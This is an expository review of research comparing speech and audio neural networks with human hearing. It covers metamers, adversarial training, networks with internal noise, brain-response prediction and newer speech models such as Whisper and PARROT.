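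Manifold capacity measures how easily a simple rule can separate such clouds. Suppose someone randomly assigns each clip to one of two groups. The rule is a flat boundary, and it succeeds if every point of every cloud lies on the correct side. If $P$ is the largest number of clouds for which such a boundary probably exists, and $N$ is the number of dimensions, the capacity is

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N}.$$

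With 1,000 dimensions and a capacity of 0.1, for example, a flat boundary could probably separate up to 100 clips. Capacity reaches its maximum of 2 when each cloud shrinks to a single point. If the 50 points of each cloud were as scattered as points from unrelated clips, the capacity would be 2/50, or 0.04.

Capacity falls as the clouds get wider. A cloud's width is $R\sqrt{D}$, where $R$ is its radius and $D$ is the number of directions in which it effectively extends. A cloud with a radius of 1 in four directions and a cloud with a radius of 0.5 in 16 directions both have a width of 2, so they are about equally hard to separate from other clouds.

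The adversarially trained network had learned to give nearly the same response to a clip and its altered versions. By the last stage before the output, the clouds of attacked clips were compact, so their capacity was high.

The noisy network's clouds remained much wider, even without an attack. Repeated presentations of unaltered clips gave a capacity of only 0.097 at the noisy cochleagram and 0.81 at the last stage before the output. The layers in between removed much but not all of the noise. A network without noise always produces the same point for the same clip, which gives a capacity of 2.

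But small attacks hardly reduced the noisy network's capacity any further. Its responses to attacked clips were about as spread out as those to unaltered clips. With the noise switched off, its clouds of responses became compact, like those of the adversarially trained network.

Dapello, Feather and colleagues tailored the attacks to each network, which could have made some clouds wider than others. They therefore repeated the analysis with the same random perturbations for every network, and the main differences remained.

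### How noise hides a small attack

An attack on the waveform shifts the cochleagram. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the shifted cochleagram will often look like one the original clip could have produced. The later layers receive only the noisy cochleagram, so they cannot reliably respond to such a small shift.

For a single fixed attack, the amount of overlap follows from the normal distribution. If the attack shifts the cochleagram by $d$, the overlap between the noisy versions of the original and shifted cochleagrams is

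$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d \rVert_2}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An overlap of 1 means that nothing could tell the two apart, and 0 means that they are perfectly distinguishable. The network's chance of naming the right word cannot fall by more than 1 minus the overlap. With σ = 0.125, this gives:

| L2 size of the shift | Overlap | Largest possible drop in the chance of a correct answer |
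|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 0.96 | 4 percentage points |
| 0.125 | 0.62 | 38 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 95 percentage points |

The noise can't hide a shift of 0.5, even though its total L2 norm is about 36. The noise is spread over 82,290 directions, and only the part along the direction of the shift can hide it. That part has a standard deviation of 0.125.

Overlap therefore guarantees protection only against very small shifts. The network may withstand larger ones, because an attack does the most damage possible only if the network's answer depends on exactly the direction of the shift. Training with noise may have made the network less likely to depend on that direction, which would explain why some robustness remains when the noise is off.

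Dapello, Feather and colleagues also measured the overlap directly. For each of ten clips, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish noisy cochleagrams of the original from those of attacked versions. The classifiers made more mistakes when the attacks were weaker, as expected. The test probably overstates the overlap, since a linear classifier trained on a few thousand examples can miss differences that a network could use.

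More noise masks larger attacks, but as σ increased, the noisy responses to different words also became harder to separate, until the network could no longer do the task. This trade-off explains why robustness peaked at an intermediate noise level.

The peak may depend on using the same amount of noise everywhere. Dapello, Feather and colleagues also tested a small image network in which the noise grew with each unit's activation, which is closer to how neurons behave. Its robustness rose with the noise and then leveled off. They did not try this kind of noise in a speech network.

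### Whether the noisy network hears more like a person

Dapello, Feather and colleagues infer that a network that withstands more attacks has learned a more human-like representation. This is true in the limited sense that people also ignore many of the changes that fool a standard network. But the robust network may also ignore changes that people notice.

Noise hides any small enough change to the cochleagram, whether or not people can hear it. The researchers chose the amount of noise that made the network most robust, without matching it to measurements from the ear or the auditory nerve. The evidence from vision is not encouraging either. VOneAlexNet was also trained with internal noise, and its metamers were much less recognizable than those of a similarly robust network.

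The noisy speech network's metamers might still be easier to recognize than a standard network's, for two reasons. Large noise should lead a network to combine many cues, and a sound that matches more of the cues is more likely to resemble the word. With its noise off, the network also responds to small perturbations much as an adversarially trained network does, and most adversarially trained speech networks have more recognizable metamers than standard ones. But these responses were measured only for sounds very close to natural speech, and late-stage metamers can be far from it.

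Listening tests could settle the matter, but none appear to have been published for this network. Dapello, Feather and colleagues report none, and the network is not among the 17 speech networks in the 2023 metamer study. Feather's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating Machine Learning Models of Sensory Systems* (2023), covers both metamers and networks with internal noise, but in separate studies.

Such a test would need to deal with the noise, because a metamer cannot match activations that change with every presentation. The simplest solution would be to switch off the noise while generating the metamers. Another would be to use the same noise sample throughout, as Feather and colleagues did for VOneAlexNet.

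The noisy network would also be a better control for adversarial training than the tiny random perturbations used in 2023. If its metamers were as recognizable as those of an adversarially trained network, the gain in recognizability would not depend on choosing perturbations that fool the network. If they were no more recognizable than a standard network's, that would be strong evidence that a speech network can become robust without its metamers becoming easier to recognize.

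## Metamers compared with other networks and with brain responses

Each listening test needs its own group of people, and many networks, including the noisy speech network, appear never to have been tested this way. For a new network, it would be easier to measure how well other networks recognize its metamers or how well its activations predict responses in the human auditory cortex. Feather and colleagues compared both measurements with their listeners' answers in 2023. Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers as people did, but how well a network predicted brain responses was little guide to whether people could recognize its metamers.

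### Playing each network's metamers to the others

Feather and colleagues played the metamers of each of 17 speech networks to the other 16. For each source network, they recorded how often each of the other 16 chose the word in the reference sound and averaged the results.

Metamers of the adversarially trained CochResNet50 networks transferred better than those of the standard network (P = 0.011 for the three networks trained on altered waveforms, P < 0.001 for the two trained on altered cochleagrams). The waveform group includes the network with an L2 limit of 1, whose metamers people found no easier to recognize than the standard network's.

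Feather and colleagues calculated these P values by shuffling the labels for which kind of network had produced each set of metamers, separately for each recognizing network. The gains should therefore hold for other recognizing networks of the same sort. They are less certain to hold for other source networks, because the comparison used metamers from only one standard CochResNet50.

Feather and colleagues also compared the networks' average recognition of metamers with human recognition at 144 stages (eight in each of nine CochResNet50 networks and nine in each of eight CochCNN9 networks) and found a strong correlation. Depth alone would produce much of this correlation, because nearly any observer recognizes metamers from the earliest stages and few recognize those from the last ones. A stricter comparison would keep the stage fixed and vary only the training.

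The gains from adversarial training are better evidence that networks and people agree, because they come from comparing the same stages. Networks and people also agreed in vision, where other networks recognized LowpassAlexNet's metamers more often than VOneAlexNet's (P < 0.0001), as people did, even though the two models were about equally robust.

### What better transfer implies

An idiosyncratic invariance is one that neither people nor most other networks share. Adversarial training might have removed some of a network's idiosyncratic invariances or replaced them with others just as idiosyncratic. If it had only replaced them, other networks would have kept failing to recognize the network's metamers. Other networks recognized them better after adversarial training, so Feather and colleagues concluded that the training removes some idiosyncratic invariances.

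An example with three cues shows why people and networks might fail on the same metamers. Each cue equals 1 in a recording of "bird", and the search for a metamer starts from (0, 0, 0). To recognize the word in the metamer, one network needs the second cue, another needs the third, and a listener needs any two.

| Activation of the source network | Metamer | Network that needs cue 2 | Network that needs cue 3 | Listener |
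|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue 1 | (1, 0, 0) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cue 1 + cue 2 | (1, 1, 0) | Recognizes it | Fails | Recognizes it |
| Cue 1 + cue 2 + cue 3 | (1, 1, 1) | Recognizes it | Recognizes it | Recognizes it |

The networks' and the listener's recognition rises together, even though neither recognizing network uses the same cues as the listener. The first metamer is hard for all of them to recognize because the source network discards so much of the sound. A strong correlation between network and human recognition is therefore evidence about the source network, and doesn't show that the recognizing networks hear as people do.

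The conclusion that adversarial training removes idiosyncratic invariances is open to question because nine of the 17 speech networks were trained this way. If the training gives networks new invariances in common, they could recognize one another's metamers while remaining just as idiosyncratic as a group. Averaging over only the eight networks without adversarial training would test this. People also found most of the adversarially trained networks' metamers easier to recognize, which is evidence against shared invariances being the full explanation. As with human recognition, however, better transfer between networks could partly reflect the search finding fewer of a network's idiosyncratic metamers rather than fewer existing.

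Feather and colleagues suggest using other networks to screen for metamers that people would not recognize. This would take less effort than testing people, but it would miss invariances that similar networks share. In a 2019 study, speech networks that differed only in their starting weights recognized each other's metamers even when people could not. A screen should therefore include networks with different designs and training. A network probably has a problem if its metamers fail this screen, but metamers that pass still need to be tested on human listeners.

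### Whether people have private invariances too

The transfer results give some support to the objection that people might also have idiosyncratic invariances. If networks trained on the same task fail to recognize each other's metamers, perhaps any recognition system would fail to recognize another's. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing removed many such invariances from networks, and that they had tried only a few of the possible changes. This does not settle whether human brains have them too.

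But even if the objection is correct, the networks still fail as models of individual people. Listeners as a group recognized very few late-stage metamers of the standard networks, so these networks' invariances don't match those of a typical listener, whatever invariances are unique to each listener. The objection does suggest a different explanation for the mismatch, which might be ordinary variation among recognizers rather than something peculiar to artificial networks.

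*From Predefined Auditory Stimuli to Brain-Guided Generative Auditory Neuroscience* (Li and He, 2026) describes images synthesized to activate a particular person's visual cortex. In several higher-order regions, these images evoked stronger responses in that person than images synthesized for other people or for the group. Synthetic stimuli can evidently reveal differences between brains, but this result doesn't establish that one person's metamers would be unrecognizable to another, because a stronger response doesn't show invariance. Li and He propose a similar experiment for hearing, which would use one listener's responses to make sounds and test whether those sounds have the same neural effects in others.

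### Matching several networks at once

If a network's metamers are unrecognizable because of its own peculiarities, matching several networks at once should help. Write $M_i$ for the metamers that network $i$ has for a given reference. An input that matches $n$ networks must lie in all of these sets:

$$M_1 \cap M_2 \cap \dots \cap M_n$$

Adding a network can only shrink this set, because it excludes any change that the new network responds to. In the example with three cues, suppose one source network uses only cue 1 and another uses only cue 2. Matching both networks gives (1, 1, 0), which the listener recognizes. Matching either network alone would not have produced this result.

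*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* describes a way to generate image metamers shared by several vision networks. The search takes ten steps toward matching one network, ten toward the next, and so on, for 40,000 steps in total. The researchers compared single networks with sets of three or four, and matched layers 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network. About 25 networks that weren't used to make the images then classified them.

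Metamers made from single networks quickly became unrecognizable at deeper layers, but those made from four ordinary convolutional networks remained recognizable even at the late layers. Average accuracy on these late-layer metamers was 42%, compared with less than 20% in most of the researchers' earlier experiments.

This supports the idea of idiosyncratic invariances, because none of the four networks had adversarial training. The networks stayed the same, and only the requirement to match all of them made the images easier to recognize. However, the accuracy figures come only from classifiers.

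The approach did not work with four ordinary transformers. Images made from them looked unnatural and were hard to recognize. These transformers may share invariances that most of the classifiers lack, in which case matching more such transformers would not help. Alternatively, the search may have failed to find an image that matched all four well.

The same method would suit speech networks, since they can all take the same waveform as input. If people could not recognize sounds that matched the late stages of all 17 networks, the networks would have to share some invariances that people lack. If people could recognize the sounds, the main problem would probably be invariances specific to individual networks.

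### Predicting brain responses from the 17 networks

Researchers usually compare a network with the brain by predicting brain responses from the network's activations. Feather and colleagues used existing recordings from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. The recordings came from eight people who listened to 165 two-second sounds, including speech, music, animal calls and machine noises. They divide the cortex into small units called voxels, each about two millimeters across.

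The scans give one number per voxel for each sound, so Feather and colleagues averaged each network unit's activation over the whole clip. They then used 83 of the sounds to find a weighted sum of these averages that best matched a voxel's responses. They penalized large weights because a stage can have far more units than there are sounds, which would otherwise allow a perfect but meaningless fit. They tested the weighted sum by predicting the voxel's responses to the other 82 sounds, and repeated the process for ten random divisions of the sounds.

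If $r$ is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, the score is

$$\frac{r^2}{r_v \, r_{\hat v}},$$

where $r_v$ is the reliability of the voxel's responses across scans and $r_{\hat v}$ is the reliability of the predictions. For example, a correlation of 0.6 with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 gives 0.36/0.72, or 0.5. The network then accounts for half of the variation that isn't noise.

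For each network, Feather and colleagues took the stage that best predicted brain responses and compared how well it predicted them with how often people recognized its metamers. The table shows the correlation between these two measures across the 17 networks. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation likely given the noise in both measures. The intervals are rough estimates based on the number of networks.

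| Voxels | Rank correlation with recognizability | Corrected P | Noise ceiling | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of auditory cortex | −0.06 | 1.0 | 0.87 | −0.54 to 0.45 |
| Speech-selective | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.12 to 0.83 |

The results for auditory cortex as a whole show fairly clearly that networks that predict brain responses better don't tend to have more recognizable metamers. The interval lies far below the noise ceiling.

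The correlation of 0.58 for speech-selective voxels is harder to interpret. Feather and colleagues emphasize that it was not significant and was well below the ceiling of 0.78. But they corrected for five comparisons (all of auditory cortex and four regions within it), and without the correction the P value would be about 0.016. Dividing the correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of 0.74 in the absence of noise. One would also most expect a relationship in these voxels, since the listeners' task was to recognize words. With only 17 networks, a strong relationship remains possible.

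Even a real correlation might only reflect a difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest, as with robustness. Comparing many networks with the same kind of training would help settle this.

Feather and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which does not fit any weights. It measures how different the responses to each pair of sounds are in the brain and in the network, then correlates the two sets of differences. The conclusions were similar, so the weak relationship over auditory cortex is probably not an artifact of the fitting.

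### What predictions for natural sounds can miss

Tuckute and colleagues found that in most audio networks, the deep stages best predicted responses in nonprimary auditory cortex, the areas beyond the first cortical region to process sound. Yet people usually can't recognize speech metamers generated from deep stages. Both results can hold because features that occur together in natural sounds don't have to occur together in a metamer.

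Suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, are always equal in natural sounds. A voxel's response is $2b$, but the model represents only $a$.

| Sound | $a$ | $b$ | Voxel's response | Prediction from $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural sound | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second natural sound | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Metamer of the second sound | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The model predicts the responses to natural sounds perfectly, so testing it on more of them would never reveal the error that the metamer reveals immediately.

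This problem affects a well-known hand-built model of auditory cortex. The model passes a cochleagram through a bank of spectrotemporal filters, each responding to energy that fluctuates at a certain rate over time and with a certain spacing across frequency. Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018) note that it had predicted fMRI responses well throughout auditory cortex. They synthesized sounds that matched natural ones in the model and played both to people in a scanner. If the model is correct, sounds that produce the same response in it should also produce the same response in the brain, an argument that also appears in *Sonification of Auditory Models via Synthesis of Statistically Matched Stimuli*.

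The natural and matched sounds evoked nearly the same responses in primary auditory cortex but very different responses in nonprimary regions, including those selective for speech or music. The model's predictions for natural sounds had shown this contrast less clearly, which Norman-Haignere and McDermott attribute to correlated features.

*Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex* reports that, unlike in humans, natural and model-matched sounds produced similar responses throughout the ferret's auditory cortex, even when the natural sounds were ferret calls. The filters may therefore describe much of the ferret's auditory cortex reasonably well but miss something that human nonprimary cortex adds.

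Feather and colleagues included this filter model in their listening tests, and people could not recognize speech metamers made from its time-averaged statistics. This result agrees with the brain scans. Like the texture statistics, the filters capture some features of hearing but leave out others that people need to recognize speech.

Playing metamers of CochResNet50 to people in a scanner would apply the same test to a trained speech network. If metamers from a given stage evoked the same responses as natural speech in primary auditory cortex but not in speech-selective regions, that would show where in the brain the network's invariances stop matching human ones, which a listening test alone can't show.

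Predicting responses to 165 varied sounds is also a poor test of word recognition, because a network can predict many of the differences between responses just by distinguishing speech from music and machine sounds. Averaging over two seconds also discards much of the information about the order of events, and words depend on that order.

### Newer comparisons with auditory cortex

Recent studies have tested many more audio models on the same 165 sounds. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models with brain responses from the original eight listeners and 20 others. The models that best predicted responses in auditory cortex included recent ones trained without human labels to fill in missing parts of speech, music and environmental sounds.

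Pepino and colleagues also scored each model on six tasks, such as identifying a spoken command or a musical genre. Overall performance correlated with how well the models predicted brain responses, at about 0.9 in both sets of recordings and about 0.7 without the four worst models. The researchers suggest that better models converge on a representation shared with the brain.

For word recognition, the evidence of convergence is much weaker. Once the researchers excluded the worst models, performance on the two speech tasks correlated little or not at all with brain prediction. Models trained only on speech also predicted brain responses less well than models trained on varied sounds, which is understandable because most of the 165 sounds are not speech. A network could therefore get much better at recognizing words with little change in how well it predicts brain responses.

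The study uses only natural sounds, so it doesn't test invariance. Two systems may represent natural sounds similarly but still differ in how they represent sounds that are far from natural, including most late-stage metamers.

Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic auditory models replicate signatures of human auditory cortex*, give another reason to doubt that networks can be distinguished by how well they predict brain responses. They trained versions of CochResNet50 in which units close together on a simulated sheet of cortex have to respond to similar sounds. These versions developed smooth maps of sound frequency, as the brain does, while the ordinary version did not. Yet all the versions predicted fMRI responses almost equally well.

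Al-Tahan and colleagues, who include Feather, ask whether the networks are the same or the evaluations are too insensitive to detect their differences. A further analysis suggests that the evaluations are too insensitive. They split the responses of the brain and of each network into six components and compared those selective for speech. The median correlation with the brain's speech component was 0.56 for the networks with maps and 0.30 for the ordinary network.

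This doesn't mean that the networks with maps have more human-like invariances. Rearranging a network's units would change its map but not its metamers, because the same activations would still have to match. Training for a smooth map may also change what the units respond to, which could affect the metamers, but the study includes no metamers to test this.

Different comparisons with the brain can also rank models differently. *Signatures of the Auditory Cortex Reveal Discrepancies Across Speech Recognition Models* describes simulated versions of fMRI experiments on speech, in which models trained to recognize units smaller than words, such as phonemes, best reproduced the response patterns of human auditory cortex. Models trained without labels or on whole words, as CochResNet50 and CochCNN9 were, reproduced them less well. In the study by Pepino and colleagues, however, models trained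 without labels did best. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different models and measurements.

Such simulations can test an invariance if an experiment happens to vary the right property of the sound. With metamers, the researcher doesn't need to know in advance what a network ignores.

*A hierarchy of processing complexity and timescales for natural sounds* (2025) describes recordings from inside the brains of 20 people being evaluated for epilepsy surgery. Activations from a sound-recognition network predicted these responses accurately. Electrodes can follow rapid changes that fMRI blurs together, but even with electrodes, researchers can't separate features that always occur together in the natural sounds they use.

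### Sounds synthesized from brain activity

Researchers can also work in the other direction and generate sounds from measured brain activity, usually to reconstruct what a person heard. Park, Tsukamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Natural sounds can be reconstructed from human neuroimaging data*, estimated a network's activations from fMRI responses and then turned those activations into sound with a generative audio model. *Reconstructing voice identity from noninvasive auditory cortex recordings* reports that reconstructed voices preserved important aspects of the speaker's identity in tests with both listeners and classifiers.

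Successful reconstructions show that the recordings contain information about the original sound, but not which other sounds the brain would treat as equivalent. A generative model tends to produce plausible sounds, so it can fill in natural details that were absent from the brain recordings. Feather and colleagues avoided using such a model when they made metamers.

Xing, Formisano and Riecke (2026) come closer to testing invariance in *Deep Sound Synthesis Matched to Brain Activity Recapitulates Preferential Responses*. They used a neural network to synthesize sounds from activity patterns in speech- and music-selective regions of the cortex. The sounds were acoustically unlike natural speech and music, but listeners' cortical responses and judgments were similar to those for the natural categories.

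People therefore accept some very unnatural sounds as speech-like or music-like. This makes it harder to argue that listeners fail to recognize metamers simply because the sounds are strange. It also shows that human hearing has some broad invariances, at least for identifying the kind of sound.

But deciding that a sound is speech is much easier than identifying one word out of 793. A sound could activate speech-selective cortex without containing a recognizable word, and some unrecognizable metamers of speech networks might do the same. The synthesis also depended on an artificial network's features, so the sounds may partly reflect that network's own invariances. The study tests whether certain unnatural sounds preserve a category, not whether the brain and a speech network have the same invariances for words.

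Li and He propose a more direct approach. Researchers would start with a sound that reliably evokes a certain brain response, search for different sounds that evoke the same response, and find where the match fails. Using responses that distinguish words would produce something close to metamers of a human brain region, which researchers could play to speech networks. With fMRI, the match would be only approximate because each voxel combines the activity of many neurons, so two sounds could activate different neurons while producing the same total.

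## How far current speech models respond to sound as listeners do

The metamer experiments used convolutional networks that identify single words, but speech researchers now rely largely on other kinds of model. wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM are self-supervised encoders, which learn from recordings without transcripts by predicting hidden stretches of speech. Whisper is a recognizer trained to transcribe speech using 680,000 hours of audio from the web, compared with about 128 hours of clips in the 2019 training set for word recognition. Speech language models respond to spoken input much as a chatbot responds to text.

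### No metamer listening tests of these models

No one appears to have published a listening test with metamers of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM, Whisper or a speech language model, or with sounds made from an adversarially trained version of one of them. It is therefore unknown whether people could recognize metamers from the late stages of these models, or whether adversarial training would make them easier to recognize.

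In their 2023 study, Feather and colleagues tested self-supervised networks for images but not for speech. Both of their speech architectures learned from labeled words. People could not recognize late-stage metamers of the self-supervised image networks, just as they could not recognize those of the supervised ones. Learning from labels is therefore not the only cause of unrecognizable image metamers, but nobody has checked whether the same is true for speech.

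Later metamer research has mostly turned to other topics. For example, *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to networks that process graphs, which are sets of items joined by links. The McDermott Lab's *Selected Publications*, which runs to April 2026, has no title on metamers after the 2023 study.

The metamer method should also work on newer speech models. Feather and colleagues note that the search works for any stage built from differentiable operations, and the newer models consist largely of such operations because they learn by gradient descent. A self-supervised encoder does not output a word, however, so researchers could not directly check that a metamer keeps the right one. Feather and colleagues solved this problem for image networks by training a linear classifier on top of each network.

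In the meantime, researchers have compared newer models with people on sounds that they chose or made without reference to a model's activations.

### Distorted and noisy speech

In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) gave distorted speech to convolutional, recurrent and transformer recognizers and compared their errors with published results from people.

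One distortion cuts a recording into short pieces and reverses each piece. People understand the speech perfectly when the pieces last 5 to 50 milliseconds, and partly even when they last more than 100. The recognizers' errors changed with piece length in a similar way. Their errors also resembled people's when the researchers stretched or compressed the speech. When silence or noise replaced parts of the speech, the recognizers differed more from one another. A self-supervised transformer that takes in the waveform directly, as wav2vec 2.0 does, came closest to people.

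Every recognizer failed on "repackaged" speech. To make it, an experimenter might cut speech into 250-millisecond pieces, play each piece three times as fast so that it lasts 83 milliseconds, and add 167 milliseconds of silence after it to restore the original pace. People struggle with speech this fast when it has no added silences, but understand much more when it does. Adding silences never helped the recognizers, and their errors increased as the silences grew longer.

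The recognizers are more sensitive than listeners to the inserted silences, which is the same kind of mismatch as adversarial vulnerability. But the researchers did not search for the most harmful silences, so the experiment measures robustness to a distortion, not adversarial robustness.

The similar curves for other distortions are weaker evidence than they might seem. Adolfi and colleagues point out that these curves may reflect how information is distributed in speech. If the cues to a word change every 50 milliseconds or so, reversing segments much longer than that will disrupt the cues for any recognizer, however it uses them. Two systems can therefore fail at the same level of distortion without discarding the same information.

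Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, tested Whisper with sentences that clinics use to diagnose hearing loss. They measured its speech reception threshold, the ratio of speech to noise at which it recognizes half of the words. For unpredictable American English sentences, the largest version of Whisper performed like a person with mild hearing impairment. For German sentences in reverberant rooms, its threshold was at least 5.9 dB worse than people's, which means it needed speech about four times as powerful, relative to the noise, to do as well.

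These thresholds do not predict how well a model will withstand an attack. Training on noisy recordings, for instance, did not protect the wav2vec recognizer that Pizzi and colleagues attacked. A human-like threshold also would not show that a model relies on the same cues as people.

### Everyday sounds

Alavilli and McDermott tested a much wider range of distortions, but used environmental sounds instead of speech. Their 170 listeners heard a distorted one-second recording, such as a cough or a car, then said whether it contained a named kind of sound. The experiment crossed 51 kinds of sound with 68 distortions, including filters, reverberation and changes of speed at various strengths.

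The researchers scored people and eight models by

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who answers "yes" on 84% of the trials that contain the sound and 16% of those that don't has a $d'$ of about 2. Someone who guesses has a $d'$ of 0.

Distortions that made recognition harder for people also tended to make it harder for the models, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.89. The models pretrained on large collections of recordings matched people best, including SSAST, a self-supervised transformer trained on speech and YouTube soundtracks. In a separate experiment, 196 people listened to mixtures of up to five undistorted sounds, and SSAST was not significantly less accurate than they were.

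With distorted sounds, however, people were more accurate than every model. The gap was especially large when a filter removed part of the frequency range. Alavilli and McDermott suggest that people have more experience with filtered sounds because they often hear things through walls and windows.

None of the distortions was adversarial, because the researchers did not tailor them to a model's weaknesses. The experiment is good for finding changes that cause errors in a model but not in a person. It is much less likely to show that a model is insensitive to differences people rely on, because 68 distortions cover very few of the ways a recording's 44,100 samples can change.

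### Speech sounds without familiar words

Among recent models, PARROT matches people most closely on speech. *A Model of Continuous Speech Recognition Reveals the Role of Context* (Elbanna and McDermott, 2025) describes the network, which has the same kind of simulated ear as the metamer networks. The simulated ear feeds six convolutional layers and then six recurrent layers, which pass information both forward and backward in time, so later sounds can affect how the network processes earlier ones. PARROT transcribes continuous speech into either letters or phonemes, the sound units that distinguish words. Elbanna and McDermott trained it on 7.5 million utterances.

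To prevent people from using their knowledge of words, the researchers synthesized nonwords that follow English sound patterns, and listeners typed what they heard. The phoneme error rate counts wrong, missing and extra phonemes as a share of those in the nonword:

| Listener or model | Phoneme error rate | Correlation with people across phonemes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | – |
| PARROT, phoneme version | 33% | 0.93 |
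| PARROT, letter version | 35% | 0.97 |

PARROT also tended to confuse the same phonemes as people. A version without the recurrent layers matched people less well, as did versions that could use only earlier sounds or only later ones. This supports the idea that people use sounds on both sides of a phoneme to identify it.

Spelling may account for some of the agreement. Elbanna and McDermott used a program to convert written answers into phonemes, and any mistakes it made would count as listening errors. If the letter version's answers went through the same program, shared conversion mistakes could help explain why its pattern of errors was closer to people's even though its overall error rate was further away.

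The published comparison doesn't vary the noise level or include adversarial perturbations, so it doesn't measure robustness to either. It also doesn't show which cues PARROT ignores. For example, "s" differs from "b" in several ways, including a longer hiss and more energy at high frequencies, so PARROT and people could both tell them apart using different cues.

PARROT would be a good candidate for a metamer test because its simulated ear is adapted from the 2023 study. Researchers could compare its results with those for CochResNet50 and CochCNN9 without also accounting for a very different input.

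### Which voices sound alike

Tang and Groh (2026) compared large encoders and Whisper with people more directly in *VIPBench*, but on voices instead of words. They collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of recordings and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The 9,800 pairs involved 100 public figures and included real recordings, synthetic clones of their voices and blends of two voices.

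For each pair of sounds, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the model's two activation vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They then correlated this similarity with the share of listeners who answered "same". The last column adjusts for disagreement among listeners, which no model could predict.

| Model | Correlation with listeners | Share of explainable variation |
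|---|---|---|
| resemblyzer | 0.656 | 61% |
| WavLM | 0.510 | 37% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.471 | 31% |
| HuBERT | 0.458 | 30% |
| Whisper | 0.226 | 7% |

Of the 11 models, Resemblyzer, which was trained to tell speakers apart, matched people most closely. The self-supervised encoders matched people best at one of their first two layers. At the last layer, their correlations with people fell to between 0.03 and 0.27.

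Whisper's low score depends partly on how the researchers measured similarity. When they gave each activation its own weight, the variation that Whisper explained rose by 10 percentage points, compared with at most 3 for the self-supervised encoders. They also tested only a smaller version of Whisper.

Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, used a different procedure. They averaged each model's activations over ten utterances per speaker, put them on a common scale and compared the results with human ratings of how similar two speakers sound. Among the speech models in their set of 43, supervised models matched the human ratings somewhat better than self-supervised ones, after adjusting for size, training data and other differences. Which kind of model matches people better may therefore depend on the procedure and the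 models tested.

A word recognizer has to ignore some differences between speakers, so a poor match with listeners on voices is not necessarily a fault. Kishi and colleagues also found that the deeper layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 matched people's ratings less well after further training to transcribe speech. Those layers may have discarded differences between voices that don't help to identify words.

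The synthetic voices exposed a mismatch between models and listeners that the real recordings alone would not have shown. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of the same person to be different people in 41% of responses. Tang and Groh used the real recordings to fit a line that predicts listeners' answers from a model's similarity score, then applied it to the synthetic voices. With all 11 models, listeners answered "same" less often than the line predicted for synthetic pairs that the model represented as very similar.

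The models may therefore be too insensitive to some differences between real and synthetic voices. This suggests that they have invariances that people lack, but the evidence is weaker than a metamer test would provide. The similarity scores were high, but the activations were not nearly identical, and almost all the synthetic voices came from one commercial system. The system made the clones to imitate a person's voice, and the researchers did not adjust them to mislead the models, so they are not adversarial examples.

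### Words that sound round or pointed

Speech language models can answer questions about audio, so researchers can ask them for the same ratings they collect from people. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied sound symbolism, the tendency to associate certain speech sounds with other qualities, in *Hearing Like Humans?*. For example, most people match the made-up word "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a pointed one.

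Researchers asked eight models to rate recordings of 536 made-up words for roundness and pointedness on seven-point scales. Ratings from the best model, Qwen3-Omni, had a correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings. The consistency of people's ratings set a ceiling of 0.84 on this correlation. Three models' ratings had no significant correlation with people's.

People's ratings were most closely related to spectral tilt, the balance between energy at low and high frequencies. Words that differed more in tilt tended to differ more in how people rated them, with a correlation of 0.43. For the models, this correlation never exceeded 0.06.

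Simpler tests with only "bouba" and "kiki" could make a model look more human than it was. MiniCPM-o-4.5 chose "rounded" for "bouba" 90% of the time, but also chose it for "kiki" 84% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash matched both words to the expected shapes every time, though its ratings of the 536 unfamiliar words correlated only 0.39 with people's. Tsai and colleagues suggest that Gemini recognized the two famous words and knew which shapes go with them.

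These recordings contained no deliberate distortions or adversarial perturbations, so the ratings do not measure robustness. Even if a model's ratings matched people's on all 536 words, that would not establish shared invariances, because the model's output could still stay the same after changes that make a word unrecognizable to people.

A poor match is also hard to interpret, because a model may represent a cue but fail to use it in its answer. The rating scales do not seem to cause the poor match, since the four models that accept images rated the roundness of shapes almost exactly as people did. *SonicBench* (2026), which tests audio language models on other basic properties of sound such as pitch, loudness and location, also reports that most perform close to random guessing. A metamer test would not depend on a model's verbal answers.

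## Whether the benefit of robustness is specific to vision

Adversarial training makes image networks more like people in two ways. Their input gradients start to look meaningful, and people recognize more of their metamers. People also recognize more metamers from most adversarially trained speech networks, but no one appears to have asked listeners whether these networks' gradients sound meaningful.

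### Gradients that look meaningful

An input gradient lists how much a small change to each pixel would raise a network's score for a label. Suppose someone repeatedly adjusts a photograph of a cat in the direction that raises the score for "dog". The picture gets grainier if the network is a standard one, but parts of a dog appear if the network was adversarially trained.

Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) note that the field has no accepted measure of this property, so researchers usually judge it by looking at the altered pictures.

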